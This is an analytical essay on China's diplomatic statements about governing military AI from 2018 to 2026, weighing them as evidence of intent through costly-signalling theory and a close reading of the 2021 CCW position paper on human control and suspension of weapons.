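# China's Statements on Governing Military AI as Evidence of Its Intentions

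## Who speaks for China on military AI, and where?

Since 2018 the Chinese government has issued papers, initiatives and summit statements on how armed forces should use artificial intelligence. Its diplomats have called for human control over weapons, warned against an arms race and urged the major powers to show restraint. Meanwhile, China's military, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), has been building AI into its equipment and planning, and China has declined to endorse several texts other governments wrote on the subject. Analysts disagree about what the statements reveal about China's intentions. The answer depends on who issues them, in which forum and with what legal weight.

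### What military AI covers

Most military AI does not fire weapons. Armed forces use it to predict engine failures, route supplies and sort drone and satellite images faster than analysts can. Decision-support software is closer to combat. It merges sensor data, proposes targets or compares plans of attack, and a commander then chooses. One long-running worry in the field is how much the commander really decides when a list of targets arrives in seconds and nobody has time to check it.

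Autonomous weapons, under the UN's working description, identify, select and engage targets without human intervention. Some ships' guns have done roughly that against incoming missiles for decades. AI could also be used in nuclear warning systems, where it might classify a radar track as an attack, and in the command systems leaders would use to order a launch. These uses differ enough that a promise about one may not cover the others. For example, a government could keep every weapon under human control and still let software draw up the target list.

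### The diplomats and the army

China's statements come mostly from the Foreign Ministry, particularly its Department of Arms Control. Li Song, then China's ambassador for disarmament affairs, submitted the best-known paper in Geneva in December 2021. He called it China's first proposal on regulating military AI, according to Xinhua, the state news agency. In October 2026, the department's director-general, Sun Xiaobo, presented China's latest position at the UN in New York. According to China Daily's *China urges stronger arms control cooperation* (2026), Sun named four principles: human control, responsible use, differentiated regulation and inclusive consultation.

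The arms control department of China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs lists seven texts from November 2022 to September 2025 on its web page *Artificial Intelligence Issues*. Only one has the military domain in its title. The rest concern AI in general, including its ethics and help for developing countries that want to build it. So the department also handles much of China's civilian AI diplomacy, and the same document often covers both military and civilian AI.

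Some statements come from higher up. Xi Jinping, China's president and the Communist Party's general secretary, launched the Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023. *China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era* (2025), a white paper from the State Council Information Office, the government's publicity arm, has a chapter on security governance in "emerging fields". Mokry (2025), in *The PRC's Expanding Arms Control Agenda*, counts AI among the subjects that the white paper adds to China's arms control agenda, and takes the addition as a sign that Beijing intends to shape the norms.

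The PLA builds China's military AI systems and would use them. It answers to the Central Military Commission, a Party body that Xi chairs. The Foreign Ministry belongs to the State Council, the civilian government, and has no command over the PLA. China also has a Ministry of National Defence, but it commands no troops and deals mainly with foreign militaries and the press.

The PLA calls building its forces and operations around AI "intelligentization" (*zhinenghua*). Its planners treat this as a third stage of modernization, after mechanization, which gave the army engines and armour, and informatization, which gave it sensors and networks. The newsletter issue that covered Li's 2021 paper, *The China AI and Autonomy Report* (2021) from the American defence research organisation CNA, also summarised an article from PLA Daily, the army's official newspaper, on training officers to command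 with AI. According to the summary, the article's author expected machines to gradually take the lead in carrying out operations, while humans kept planning, final decisions and top-level control.

Outsiders know little about how China's diplomats and army coordinate. Xi heads both, so an initiative that he announces in person presumably has at least the army's acquiescence. The Defence Ministry also repeats the diplomats' language. In *China's National Defense Ministry pledges to regulate military use of AI*, the newsletter Geopolitechs reproduces remarks in which the ministry's spokesman, Wu Qian, cited China's position papers at the UN. Wu then followed the 2021 paper closely, opposing the use of an AI advantage against other countries' sovereignty and calling for weapons to stay under human control. His remarks are decent evidence that the Defence Ministry, which speaks publicly for the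 army, accepts the diplomats' position. They don't show whether PLA officers helped to draft that position, or whether anyone who designs or buys weapons follows it. An earlier case also gives reason for caution. In January 2007 the PLA destroyed a Chinese weather satellite with a missile, and the Foreign Ministry took twelve days to confirm it. Analysts have never settled whether the diplomats were stalling or had not known.

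### Four places to make a statement

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) is a UN treaty that restricts arms such as incendiaries and blinding lasers. It has 128 states parties, including China, the United States and Russia. Its specific rules are in five protocols, each binding only on the states that accept it. A group of government experts meets under the CCW in Geneva to discuss lethal autonomous weapons. Since 2023 its task has been to formulate elements of an "instrument", without deciding in advance what kind, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). In September 2026, after years of dispute over how to define these weapons, nearly 130 countries agreed on a text that does so, according to Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026).

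The CCW decides by consensus, so in practice one determined objector can stop a text. At its review conference in November 2026, a clear majority began the week in favour of negotiating a binding protocol by 2028, but Russia would not accept the word "negotiate". *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the draft was cut back overnight, with "elaborate" replacing "negotiate". The experts now have 2027 and 2028 to produce a text, but states put off deciding whether it will be binding (Jurist, *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons*, 2026). Both accounts name the United States and Russia as objectors, and neither mentions China. That omission is weak evidence about China's position, because under a consensus rule a government that shares an objection can let another state raise it.

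National papers submitted to the CCW have no legal force. These include the 2021 position paper and the later working paper in which China (2025) described its approach to military AI as responsible and constructive.

In the UN General Assembly, each of the 193 member states has one vote, a majority carries a resolution and nobody has a veto. Disarmament drafts go first to the First Committee, which has the same membership, and then to the full Assembly. Large majorities are easy to assemble because the resolutions are recommendations. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted one such majority in autumn 2026, in *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. The Assembly also collects governments' views. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs gave China's views on military AI under a 2024 resolution, in *Opportunities and Challenges Posed to International Peace and Security*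 (2025).

China sponsors its own resolution there, on international cooperation in the peaceful uses of technology, which seems to target export controls more than weapons. The First Committee adopted it at the end of October 2026. Foreign Ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning, quoted in Yicai's *外交部：中方提交和平利用科技决议得到国际社会广泛支持* (2026), said that it was the fourth such text since 2021 and that it urges states to avoid restrictive measures that conflict with their international obligations. CGTN's *중국 제출 결의안, 유엔총회서 또다시 압도적 찬성 통과* (2026) reported that the full Assembly had adopted it by early December, under a headline in which the ministry condemned technological barriers.

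The summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) are not based on a treaty and have no fixed membership. The host invites governments, companies and researchers, and each government decides at the end whether to endorse a closing text. No government can block the text, and it is not legally binding. The US-led Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, launched in 2023, works in much the same way but is not tied to a summit. The United States circulated it, and other governments may join.

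Leaders' meetings have the fewest members, usually two. Both sides must accept anything that counts as agreed, but often they issue no joint document. Each government instead publishes its own summary, called a readout, and the two may differ. After Xi met Donald Trump in Shenzhen on November 19, 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Later in the same interview, as quoted in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he put it more narrowly, saying that no "major military operation" should start without a human being involved. In the Chinese readout, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi says the two countries should ensure AI always remains under human control, with no reference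 to military use. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither side has explained how the understanding would work.

Leaders can also set up official channels and dialogues. At their Washington summit two months earlier, Trump and Xi agreed on a channel for handling AI-related incidents and on faster work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). They also agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" ("super intelligence" is the Trump administration's preferred name for AI). *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the White House said the dialogue would meet by November.

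### The main statements, 2018 to 2026

| Date | Statement or act | Forum | Form | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2018 | Position paper on lethal autonomous weapons | CCW expert group | National working paper | None |
| December 2021 | Position paper on regulating military AI | CCW review conference | National position paper | None |
| Mid-2022 | Paper sorting autonomous weapons into acceptable and unacceptable | CCW expert group | National working paper | None |
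| November 2022 | Position paper on the ethics of AI | United Nations | National position paper | None |
| February 2023 | China endorses the call to action in The Hague | REAIM | Hosts' text, open to endorsement | Political only |
| From February 2023 | China does not join the Political Declaration | US-led, outside the UN | US text, open to endorsement | Political only, for those that join |
| October 2023 | Global AI Governance Initiative | Belt and Road Forum, Beijing | Initiative that Xi announced | None |
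| September 2024 | China does not endorse the Seoul blueprint | REAIM | Hosts' text, open to endorsement | Political only, for endorsers |
| November 2024 | Biden and Xi affirm human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons | Leaders' meeting, Lima | Matching lines in two readouts | Political only |
| April 2025 | Submission on AI in the military domain | UN General Assembly | National views | None |
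| November 2025 | Arms control white paper | Published in Beijing | Government policy paper | None |
| February 2026 | China does not endorse the A Coruña text; nor does the United States | REAIM | Host's text, open to endorsement | Political only, for endorsers |
| September 2026 | Channel for AI incidents | Leaders' meeting, Washington | Announcements by both governments | Political only |
| October 2026 | Sun Xiaobo's four principles | First Committee | Speech | None |
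| October–December 2026 | China's resolution on peaceful uses of technology | First Committee, then General Assembly | Resolution by vote | Recommendation |
| November 2026 | Xi and Trump on human control of AI | Leaders' meeting, Shenzhen | Differing accounts from each side | Political at most |

Nothing listed in the table creates a legal duty for China. The CCW is the only one of these forums set up to produce binding rules, and it has not yet begun negotiating any for autonomous weapons.

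### Issuing, endorsing, voting, agreeing

News reports that "China backs human control" can rest on any of four different acts. When China issues its own text, as it did in 2021, its officials choose every word and need nobody's consent. When it endorses a text, it accepts words another government chose, usually when it is too late to amend them. A refusal to endorse is therefore ambiguous, because China may object to the limits, the drafter, the forum or a single paragraph.

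A General Assembly vote publicly records a state's position as yes, no or abstain, but only on a resolution as a whole. China abstained in November 2023, when the First Committee adopted its first resolution on autonomous weapons, and the abstention does not show which paragraph China objected to. Sponsoring a resolution is more like issuing a text, except that it also shows how many states support it. When China agrees a sentence with a rival, each side has to accept wording that the other will cite against it. Such sentences tend to be short, and the one from November 2024 covers only the decision whether to use nuclear weapons.

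China's record on military AI could have come from a government that wants restraint or from one that wants credit for asking for it. China calls for limits in its own papers while its army builds the technology those limits would cover. When other governments propose texts asking for similar restraint, China has more often than not stayed out. The United States also did not endorse the A Coruña text, and it resisted binding rules in Geneva.

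## When does a government's statement count as evidence of its intentions?

Sincere and insincere governments can publish the same paper, so a paper is evidence of a government's intentions only to the extent that one kind would be more likely to publish it than the other. Political scientists have studied this problem since the Cold War, mostly for nuclear threats, and since 2023 some have applied their answers to AI.

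Analysts tend to read China's statements in one of three ways. The restraint reading is that Beijing sincerely wants to limit military AI. The positioning reading is that it wants influence, either to help write the rules or to slow its rivals. The hedging reading is that it keeps its wording vague so that it can choose later whether to accept limits. These readings are simplifications, because a government can want several of these things at once.

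### Signals, indices and costs

The American political scientist Robert Jervis drew the basic distinction between signals and indices in *The Logic of Images in International Relations* (1970). A signal is a statement or gesture whose meaning both sides understand, such as a diplomatic note, and a deceiver can send one as easily as an honest government can. An index is behaviour that observers believe reflects what a government can do or means to do. A promise not to invade is a signal, while the position of the army's fuel trucks and field hospitals is an index. Snyder's profile of Jervis's work, *Robert Jervis* (2000), describes indices as too burdensome to fake, or too much a part of what the actor is. It also traces the current terms "cheap talk" and "costly signal" to this distinction. Cheap talk is as easy to produce insincerely as sincerely, while a costly signal is harder for an insincere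 government to send than for a sincere one.

Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, described two ways to make a signal costly. Leaders can tie their hands by making a public commitment, so that their own citizens will punish them if they back down. Or they can sink costs by spending money they can't recover, for example on mobilising troops. In Fearon's model, leaders never bluff with either kind of signal. Slantchev (2005), in *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises*, objected that mobilisation does both at once, because it costs money and also raises the chance of winning a war. When the model includes both effects, leaders can bluff, so even an expensive act can mislead.

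Most of this theory concerns threats, but China's statements on military AI are mainly assurances, which are harder to back up. A government can prove that it will fight by mobilising, but to prove that it won't, it has to give something up, often something that a peaceful government would also prefer to keep. So a sincere government may offer few assurances backed in this way, and their absence doesn't by itself show bad faith.

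### How far should a statement move an observer?

Bayes' rule gives the size of the change. In words, an observer starts with a probability for each reading, asks how likely the new evidence would be if each were true, and shifts belief towards the reading that made the evidence more likely. Write R for restraint, Q for positioning and E for the evidence, and suppose for simplicity that one of the two readings must be true. Then:

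P(R given E) = P(E given R) × P(R) ÷ [P(E given R) × P(R) + P(E given Q) × P(Q)]

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose an observer gives each reading a 50% chance, and China then publishes a paper calling for human control of weapons. A restrained government would publish such a paper 90% of the time and a positioning government 80% of the time, so the probability of restraint rises to 0.45 ÷ (0.45 + 0.40), or 53%. Suppose instead that China lets foreign inspectors examine a weapon's software, which a restrained government would do 60% of the time and a positioning government 10%. The probability of restraint then rises to 0.30 ÷ (0.30 + 0.05), or 86%.

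The inspection was less likely than the paper on either reading, but it is much stronger evidence, because the strength of evidence depends only on the ratio between its likelihoods on the two readings. That ratio is 1.125 for the paper and 6 for the inspection. About fifteen independent papers would equal one inspection, but the papers aren't independent. Once a ministry has adopted a position it repeats it, so a second paper is nearly certain on either reading and adds almost nothing.

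The result also depends on the observer's initial estimate. A sceptic who gives restraint only a 20% chance moves to 22% after the paper and to 60% after the inspection. Inaction can also be evidence. If China could have invited inspectors and chose not to, the even-handed observer's estimate falls from 50% to 31% on the same figures. That fall would be much smaller if inspection exposed so many secrets that hardly any government would agree to it.

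Nobody can measure these likelihoods for China. The rule is useful mainly because it makes observers ask how probable a statement would have been if the reading they favour less were true.

### Costly signals applied to AI

*Decoding Intentions* (Imbrie, Daniels and Toner, 2023), a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), applies this theory to AI policy, and one of its three case studies covers military AI and autonomy. It uses the four kinds of cost from *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (Quek, 2021), which added two to Fearon's pair. Installment costs, such as the cost of maintaining a military base abroad, fall due later, whatever the sender does. Reducible costs fall due at once, but the sender can recover some of them by acting as promised. Bomb shelters are a reducible cost for a state that threatens war, because they are expensive to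 build but save lives if the war comes.

| Mechanism | When the sender pays | Does later conduct change the cost? | Examples for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later | Yes, only a sender that breaks its word pays | Policy statements, votes in multilateral bodies |
| Sunk costs | At once | No | Licensing rules for algorithms, test facilities |
| Installment costs | Later | No | Continuing verification of AI systems, accounting for chips in data centres |
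| Reducible costs | At once | Yes, the sender can recover part | Investment in AI models that people can interpret |

Under this scheme, China's position papers and UN votes would count as attempts to tie its hands, which is generous unless somebody will punish a breach. In Quek's experiments, high-cost signals added credibility, while low-cost ones mostly did not. Slantchev reports the common view that democratic leaders signal better because they face open political competition. No opposition party or independent newspaper in China can attack Xi for breaking a promise about autonomous weapons. Punishment would have to come from abroad or from inside the Party, where outsiders can barely observe it.

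The CSET paper acknowledges that the idea has limits. Governments sometimes send signals without meaning to, and companies may weigh costs differently from states. Openness for the sake of signalling also conflicts with secrecy. Daniels's follow-up article on President Biden's executive order on AI, *Costly signaling* (2023), stressed that governments need to signal clearly. Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025, less than fifteen months after Biden signed it.

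Patell and Guest (2026) apply these ideas more sceptically in *Demonstrating Restraint*, which asks how the United States could convince rivals that it would not use very powerful AI to threaten their survival. They argue that sunk costs would fail because a restrained state would accept them to avoid a preventive attack, but so would an aggressive state, which has even more to gain from being left alone until it is strong enough to strike. Public pledges have a similar weakness. Voters may not punish a leader for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary, particularly if their country gains by it, and a state that becomes dominant can ignore foreign opinion. Patell and Guest see more promise in reducible costs, such as assets that a state places in escrow and forfeits if it breaks its word, but few governments have tried anything like this.

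Their argument depends on how large an advantage the technology offers. A government might sacrifice almost anything for a lasting, overwhelming advantage, but not for a better drone or a faster logistics system. For most current military AI, then, a government's willingness to make ordinary sacrifices can still show whether it is sincere. The incentive to wait still applies, however. A government that trails in a technology has good reason to call for limits whatever it plans to do later, since limits would slow the leader more.

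### What leaders and intelligence services heed

Governments don't weigh evidence according to Bayes' rule. The political scientist Keren Yarhi-Milo drew on more than 30,000 archival documents and intelligence reports to study how Britain judged Nazi Germany and how the Carter and second Reagan administrations judged the Soviet Union. She published the results as *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2013) and then as a book, *Knowing the Adversary*.

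Leaders relied heavily on vivid impressions, above all from meeting their opponents. Reagan had four summits with Mikhail Gorbachev and repeatedly cited them as reasons for trusting him. Gorbachev had also made real sacrifices, accepting unequal cuts in intermediate-range missiles and pulling troops out of Afghanistan. Reagan's defence secretary, Caspar Weinberger, saw the same acts and did not change his mind. Cyrus Vance, Carter's secretary of state, also kept his more benign view, still seeing the Soviet Union as merely opportunistic after it invaded Afghanistan, an event that transformed Carter's view.

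The intelligence services judged intentions by counting weapons. American estimates predicted a more aggressive Soviet foreign policy as Soviet forces grew, and British military intelligence judged Germany's plans largely by its rate of rearmament. Yarhi-Milo quotes George Tenet, a former director of the CIA, who said intelligence was "much better at counting heads than divining what is going on inside them." She also found some of the American reasoning circular, because analysts assumed something about Soviet intentions in order to project future forces, then used the projections to infer intentions.

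Her findings show that cheap talk often persuades observers, but she did not try to establish whether those observers were right. Neville Chamberlain and his colleagues treated Hitler's private assurances as evidence of his plans. Accounts of leaders' meetings, including Bessent's account of what Trump and Xi agreed, therefore call for particular care. The findings also help explain why specialists can disagree about the same Chinese position paper, since Weinberger and Vance had far better evidence than that and neither changed his mind.

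### Five tests

An observer can draw five questions from this work and put them to any government's statement.

A statement is stronger evidence of a government's intentions if it involves a sacrifice, such as spending money, giving up a weapon, angering an ally or overruling a faction at home. The sacrifice has to be greater for an insincere government than for a sincere one. Hosting a conference is expensive, for example, but a government that only wants prestige will happily pay for it.

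A government's statement is better evidence of its intentions if it is specific enough to be broken. If a promise is compatible with anything the government might do, no one can punish it for a breach. "Humans should remain in control" lets each army decide what control means, while "No software will transmit a launch order" names the act that would break the promise. Vague wording is what we would expect if China were hedging, but diplomats also often write vaguely just to get a text finished.

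A government's promise is weaker evidence of its intentions when other states would struggle to detect a breach. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 convention banning biological weapons, which has no inspection system, and then built a vast secret programme. AI is difficult to monitor for a different reason. Hickey (2024), in *The GPT Dilemma*, points out that general-purpose AI models make it easier to turn civilian systems to military use, which makes another state's purposes harder to read. Patell and Guest add that a rival would have to verify both that the systems it knows about are harmless and that no secret ones exist. Satellites can count missile silos, but they can't show whether a drone waits for its operator's approval before it fires, which may depend on a software setting.

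A statement is better evidence of a government's intentions if the government stands by it over time. Signalling models usually assume that a state's character stays fixed, but leaders and their aims change. Biden's executive order may have been sincere, but it was a poor guide to American policy two years later. Persistence counts most when the position has become inconvenient, as when a government still supports a ban after its own army has learned to build the weapon.

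One test of a statement is whether the government's conduct matches it. Purchases, exercises, doctrine and exports come closest to what Jervis called indices. They need careful reading because of what he called the security dilemma, in which a state that arms out of fear makes its neighbours less safe, and they arm in turn. A government might sincerely want limits on everyone and still build weapons until its rivals accept those limits. Building a weapon is much stronger evidence of bad faith if the government had unilaterally promised not to build it than if a proposed treaty would have banned it.

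The tests depend on one another. Even if a government gives up nothing by making a promise, breaking it can do the government harm if the promise is specific and breaches are visible, because other governments can hold it to its word. Precise wording adds little if nobody can see a breach.

### When cheap talk does inform

The main objection to this approach is that statements are sometimes informative even when a government would face no penalty for lying. The economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel showed in 1982 that a speaker whose interests partly overlap with the listener's can convey rough but true information, and that the information can be more precise when their interests are closer. Washington and Beijing would both lose from a nuclear war started by a false alarm. A Chinese statement about keeping AI out of nuclear launch decisions is therefore more credible than one about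 drone swarms near Taiwan, where each side could gain by misleading the other.

A statement can also be evidence of a government's intentions when making it puts a relationship at risk. Trager argues in *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy* (2010) that a threat may cause a breach that spreads to other matters between two states, so a government that cares little about the issue has reason not to make one. In *Multi-Dimensional Diplomacy*, he acknowledges that in highly adversarial settings, threats that do no direct harm to the government making them sometimes fail to change the other side's perceptions at all. The argument applies less to assurances, because they normally please the people who hear them. It would apply if China backed a rule that Russia opposed, because China would be risking its relationship with a partner it values.

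A government's promises are also more credible when other countries would punish it for breaking them. China seeks support from developing countries at the UN, and many of them want binding rules on autonomous weapons. If China broke its word on weapons, it could lose some of their goodwill, but only if they noticed and cared about the breach more than about trade and loans. Patell and Guest similarly describe diplomacy in general as noisy evidence that still has some value, particularly when officials stress the same goals over a long period.

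### Why a refusal to sign is weak evidence too

Refusing to sign a text, like signing one, can be poor evidence of a government's intentions. Restrained governments also turn texts down, sometimes because they think the limits are too weak. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a restrained government would refuse a particular declaration 60% of the time and a positioning government 70% of the time. A refusal would then lower the probability of restraint from 50% to 46%.

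Refusing to sign a non-binding text could even be evidence that a government takes its promises seriously, since such a government might reject a text it couldn't keep. A government that wanted only credit would gladly sign. The United States never joined the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel mines, yet its forces used almost none for more than two decades afterwards. The Soviet Union signed the ban on biological weapons and secretly kept developing them. The United States also declined to endorse the A Coruña text, so an observer who counts the refusal against China has to count it against the United States as well, or explain the difference.

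A refusal to sign is stronger evidence of a government's intentions when the government gives a reason that others can check. If it objects to one paragraph of a draft and still won't sign after the drafters remove it, that paragraph was probably not the reason.

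## What does the 2021 position paper ask for, and what does it leave open?

China's fullest proposal on military AI is still the Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Position Paper of the People's Republic of China on Regulating Military Applications* (2021), which Li Song submitted to the CCW review conference in Geneva on December 13, 2021. The English version has fewer than a thousand words, with a preamble about risks followed by eight paragraphs of requests. The ministry addresses these requests to "countries", in one case "especially major countries". China makes no commitments in its own name, so a reader has to assume that it intends to follow the requests itself.

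Most of the position paper's ideas were already in a speech Li gave in Geneva fifteen months earlier, *中国裁军大使李松在日内瓦裁谈会9月8日全会上的发言* (Li, 2020), which called for early rules on the military use of new technologies and condemned "technology decoupling". Zhu (2021), in *人工智能军事化的挑战及中美合作应对探讨*, notes that NATO adopted its first AI strategy in October 2021 and that a Pentagon unit published guidelines on responsible AI in November. China may have timed its paper to compete with those texts, but they can't have inspired ideas Li had put forward a year before.

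CGTN's *China submits position paper on regulating military application of AI* (2021) quotes Li as saying that the position paper offers solutions on "how to develop and use" military AI. China did not question whether armies should use AI at all.

### The eight headings

| Heading | Main requests | What a state would have to do | Kind of request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategic security | Be prudent and don't seek absolute military advantage | Settle for less than an overwhelming lead | Limit on the strongest |
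| Military policy | Never use AI to start a war or pursue hegemony | Refrain from aggression, which the UN Charter already forbids | Limit on the strongest |
| Law and ethics | Obey the laws of war and "national or regional ethical norms" | Check that new weapons are lawful and follow its own ethical code | Limit on everyone |
| Technological security | Keep weapons under human control and restrict military use of AI data | Give operators control and try to give them a way to stop each weapon; use less data | Limit on everyone |
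| Research and development | Show self-restraint and hold humans responsible | Forgo some unspecified research, assign responsibility, train operators | Limit on everyone |
| Risk management | Regulate by level of risk and avoid premature use | Sort its systems by risk, delay the most dangerous, curb their spread | Limit on everyone |
| Rule-making | Work towards a universal regime | Join talks open to all states | Process |
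| International cooperation | Help developing countries and remove technology barriers | Pay for training and loosen some export controls | Technology access |

Every limit applies equally to all states on paper, but the last column shows who would have to change course. Half the headings contain limits that China would share, though some of these would require little change from it. China has belonged since 1983 to a protocol to the Geneva Conventions that requires legal reviews of new weapons, and a government can write its "national" ethical norms to suit itself. Restricting the military use of data would be far more burdensome, since armies train image-recognition software on footage from their own drones. The ministry did not explain what it meant by that restriction.

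### Human control and the power to stop

The most important sentence, under technological security, requires that "relevant weapon systems must be under human control" and that "efforts must be made to ensure human suspension at any time." Control is compulsory, but the ministry doesn't define it. Suspension is much clearer, because an operator either can halt a weapon or can't, but states only have to make efforts to ensure it. Each government can also decide which weapons are "relevant."

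If a drone circles over an area and dives on the first enemy radar it detects, a government could say that the officer who launched it and can recall it is in control, even though the drone chooses the target. Specialists describe this officer as "on the loop", supervising the weapon, whereas a person "in the loop" approves each attack. *Disarmament with Chinese Characteristics* (2025), from the Indian think tank Takshashila Institution, predicts that China will settle for supervision, because PLA doctrine relies on AI to act faster than people can think. The suspension clause fits that prediction, because a way to stop a weapon is most useful to someone who hasn't approved each attack in advance.

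Even so, suspension "at any time" would be a serious limit if an army took it literally. Jamming can cut the link to a drone, and an underwater vehicle may be out of contact for days. The army would have to give up weapons that keep attacking after they lose contact, or make them shut down when contact is lost. Autonomy has the most military value in those conditions, so a sincere government would give up a significant military advantage, although outsiders would struggle to see whether it had.

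China's failure to define human control is weak evidence of hedging, because other governments hadn't defined it either. Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin (2026) report in *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* that CCW members were still debating the phrase "context-appropriate human control and judgment" in 2025. The United States argued that existing law doesn't require such control, while India and Israel questioned whether it would have to apply during design as well as use. In *Chinese Perspectives on Arms Control and Strategic Stability in Emerging Technologies*, Jiang, a scholar at Fudan University in Shanghai, also calls for more research on what control means in practice.

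### "Absolute" advantage and "legitimate" defence

The 2021 position paper asks states to "refrain from seeking absolute military advantage" but doesn't define how much advantage would count as absolute. Chinese officials use similar words about the United States. In October 2026, Chinese envoy Sun Xiaobo complained of American spending on nuclear forces, the Golden Dome missile-defence system and forces stationed near other nuclear powers, according to Xinhua's *Chinese envoy blasts U.S. obsession with absolute strategic advantages at UNGA* (2026).

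The underlying fear is reasonable, because a country could no longer deter an attack if an enemy could find and destroy most of its missiles and shoot down the rest. AI might help the enemy find them. Rust (2025), in *How Should We Read China's First White Paper on Arms Control*, notes that Chinese analysts have long cited American missile defences as a main reason for enlarging China's nuclear arsenal.

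However, China could catch up with the United States, or even move somewhat ahead, without breaching the clause. The clause would restrain China only if China were close to an overwhelming lead, and until then China's support for it is weak evidence of what China intends.

The paragraph on military policy sets limits, but it also allows states to continue "developing advanced weapon systems" and strengthening their "legitimate defense capabilities". China calls its entire defence policy defensive, so by its own account all its weapons count as defensive. China also opposes using an advantage in AI to undermine "the sovereignty and territorial security of other countries". Beijing regards Taiwan as part of China, so by its reading the clause would not cover an attack on Taiwan, which is probably the war the PLA prepares for most.

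### The request for technology

The final paragraph is about trade as much as weapons. China opposes "drawing ideological lines or overstretching the notion of national security" and wants states to remove "man-made barriers" in science and technology. Such barriers were in dispute at the time. On December 10, 2021, three days before Li presented the paper, the US Treasury imposed sanctions on SenseTime, then China's largest AI company, over the surveillance of Uyghurs. CNA reported that the company had been on an American export blacklist since 2019.

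To comply, the United States would have to relax at least some of its controls. But the same chips can train a chatbot or a targeting system, and the paper's risk-management paragraph asks states to stop military AI from spreading. Li's 2020 speech had suggested reconciling these goals through an export-control system that was open to all countries and treated them equally. The 2021 paper contains no such proposal. China doesn't object to export controls in principle. The 2025 white paper from its State Council Information Office cites China's own control list for dual-use goods, which took effect in December 2024.

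China's language about the right to peaceful uses resembles the bargain in the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which states without nuclear weapons agreed not to acquire them and kept a right to civilian nuclear technology. The 2021 paper, however, would give states access to technology without requiring them to give up any particular weapon. This is the clause that best fits the positioning reading, because China would benefit at once while its main rival made the concessions. But a government that sincerely wanted restraint could have asked for the same access, because it would also want chips.

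### What is missing

China did not propose banning any weapon. It also did not suggest inspections, a deadline or a duty to report, so no state would have to show that it was complying. The Pentagon had published a directive on autonomy in weapons in 2012, and China could have offered to report in the same way, by publishing its own rules without revealing how any system worked.

The paper doesn't mention nuclear weapons, although diplomats usually have them in mind when they speak of "strategic stability". The reason may be the forum, since the CCW covers only conventional weapons. But China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs also left nuclear weapons out of its April 2025 submission on military AI to the General Assembly, where it was free to mention them.

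Some of these gaps are normal in a national position paper, which is a starting point for negotiation rather than a draft treaty. But China's 2018 and 2022 papers specifically on autonomous weapons went further towards specifying which weapons it would prohibit, so the omissions in 2021 were probably deliberate.

### First reactions

Megha Pardhi, an analyst at the Takshashila Institution, argued in Asia Times that Beijing wanted to "project itself as a responsible international player". She pointed to stock words such as "ethics" and "openness", and suggested that China feared it could not catch up in military AI. She thought the opposite explanation, that the PLA had already reached the level it wanted, was unlikely. The clause on absolute advantage does suit a country that is behind. The stock words are weaker evidence, because diplomats from a sincere government would use them too.

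Pardhi's practical objection is harder to answer. She wrote that AI is a family of techniques, not a single technology, and that armies can use models trained on civilian data. She concluded that the proposal's caveats might make it meaningless. She has good grounds, since the ministry defines neither "AI" nor "relevant" weapons. Regulating by level of risk would be one way to avoid the problem, because regulators could judge each use separately, but the paper doesn't set out any levels.

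She also compared the paper to nuclear policy. She thought the word "proliferation" implied that China saw AI as a weapon of mass destruction and that a few powers would end up dictating the rules, and that the clause against starting wars resembled China's no-first-use pledge. Neither comparison fits well. Diplomats also speak of the proliferation of missiles and small arms, and the paper calls for a universal regime, not one dictated by a few powers. Under the no-first-use pledge, China would not use nuclear weapons first even after a war had begun. The AI clause forbids using AI to start a war, but it doesn't stop a state from being the first to use any AI weapon it has once fighting is under way.

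The Next Web's *China's new AI policy doesn't prevent it from building autonomous weapons* (2021) called the paper "gibberish" and claimed that it didn't mention restricting machines that choose and fire on targets by themselves. The article quoted the paragraph on law and ethics but not the sentence on human control and suspension, which is at least a restriction in principle. Its headline is still right, because without a definition of control, China could build a weapon that selects its own targets and say that a supervisor controls it. But the article's evidence about Chinese military thinking is poor. One of the "military leaders in China" it cites is a colonel whose institute belongs to Taiwan's National Defense University.

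The official account made more of the paper than its text supports. Zhao (2021), in *Proposal made to limit military use of AI tech*, quotes the Foreign Ministry spokesman Wang Wenbin as saying that the move aimed at "advocating the principle of 'AI for good'", which is a fair description. *Tight rein on AI for military use* (2021), an editorial in the state newspaper China Daily, went further, claiming that countries should avoid "the weaponizing of AI" and that developing AI for military uses was "the wrong path". The ministry had made neither claim. It mentioned concern about weaponization but accepted that states would go on developing advanced weapons. The editorial also accused the United States by name of drawing ideological lines and stretching the idea of national security, so the closing clause was almost certainly aimed at the United States.

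### How the wording changed

China has returned to the paper repeatedly. Its April 2025 submission reduced the paper's eight headings to five principles: prudence, a people-centred approach, "AI for good", agile governance (rules that can adapt quickly) and multilateralism. The submission kept human control but dropped the call for suspension at any time, the limit on military data and the request for self-restraint in research. The ministry added one practical idea, a system for testing and assessing AI according to risk.

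The November 2025 white paper has a four-paragraph section on military AI. It repeats that weapons must be under human control, and Mokry quotes the Chinese text as requiring this "at all times". The official English version omits those words and gives the purpose of control as "to prevent unauthorized actions". Preventing unauthorized actions is a commander's concern, and an army can do it while still authorizing a machine to choose its own targets.

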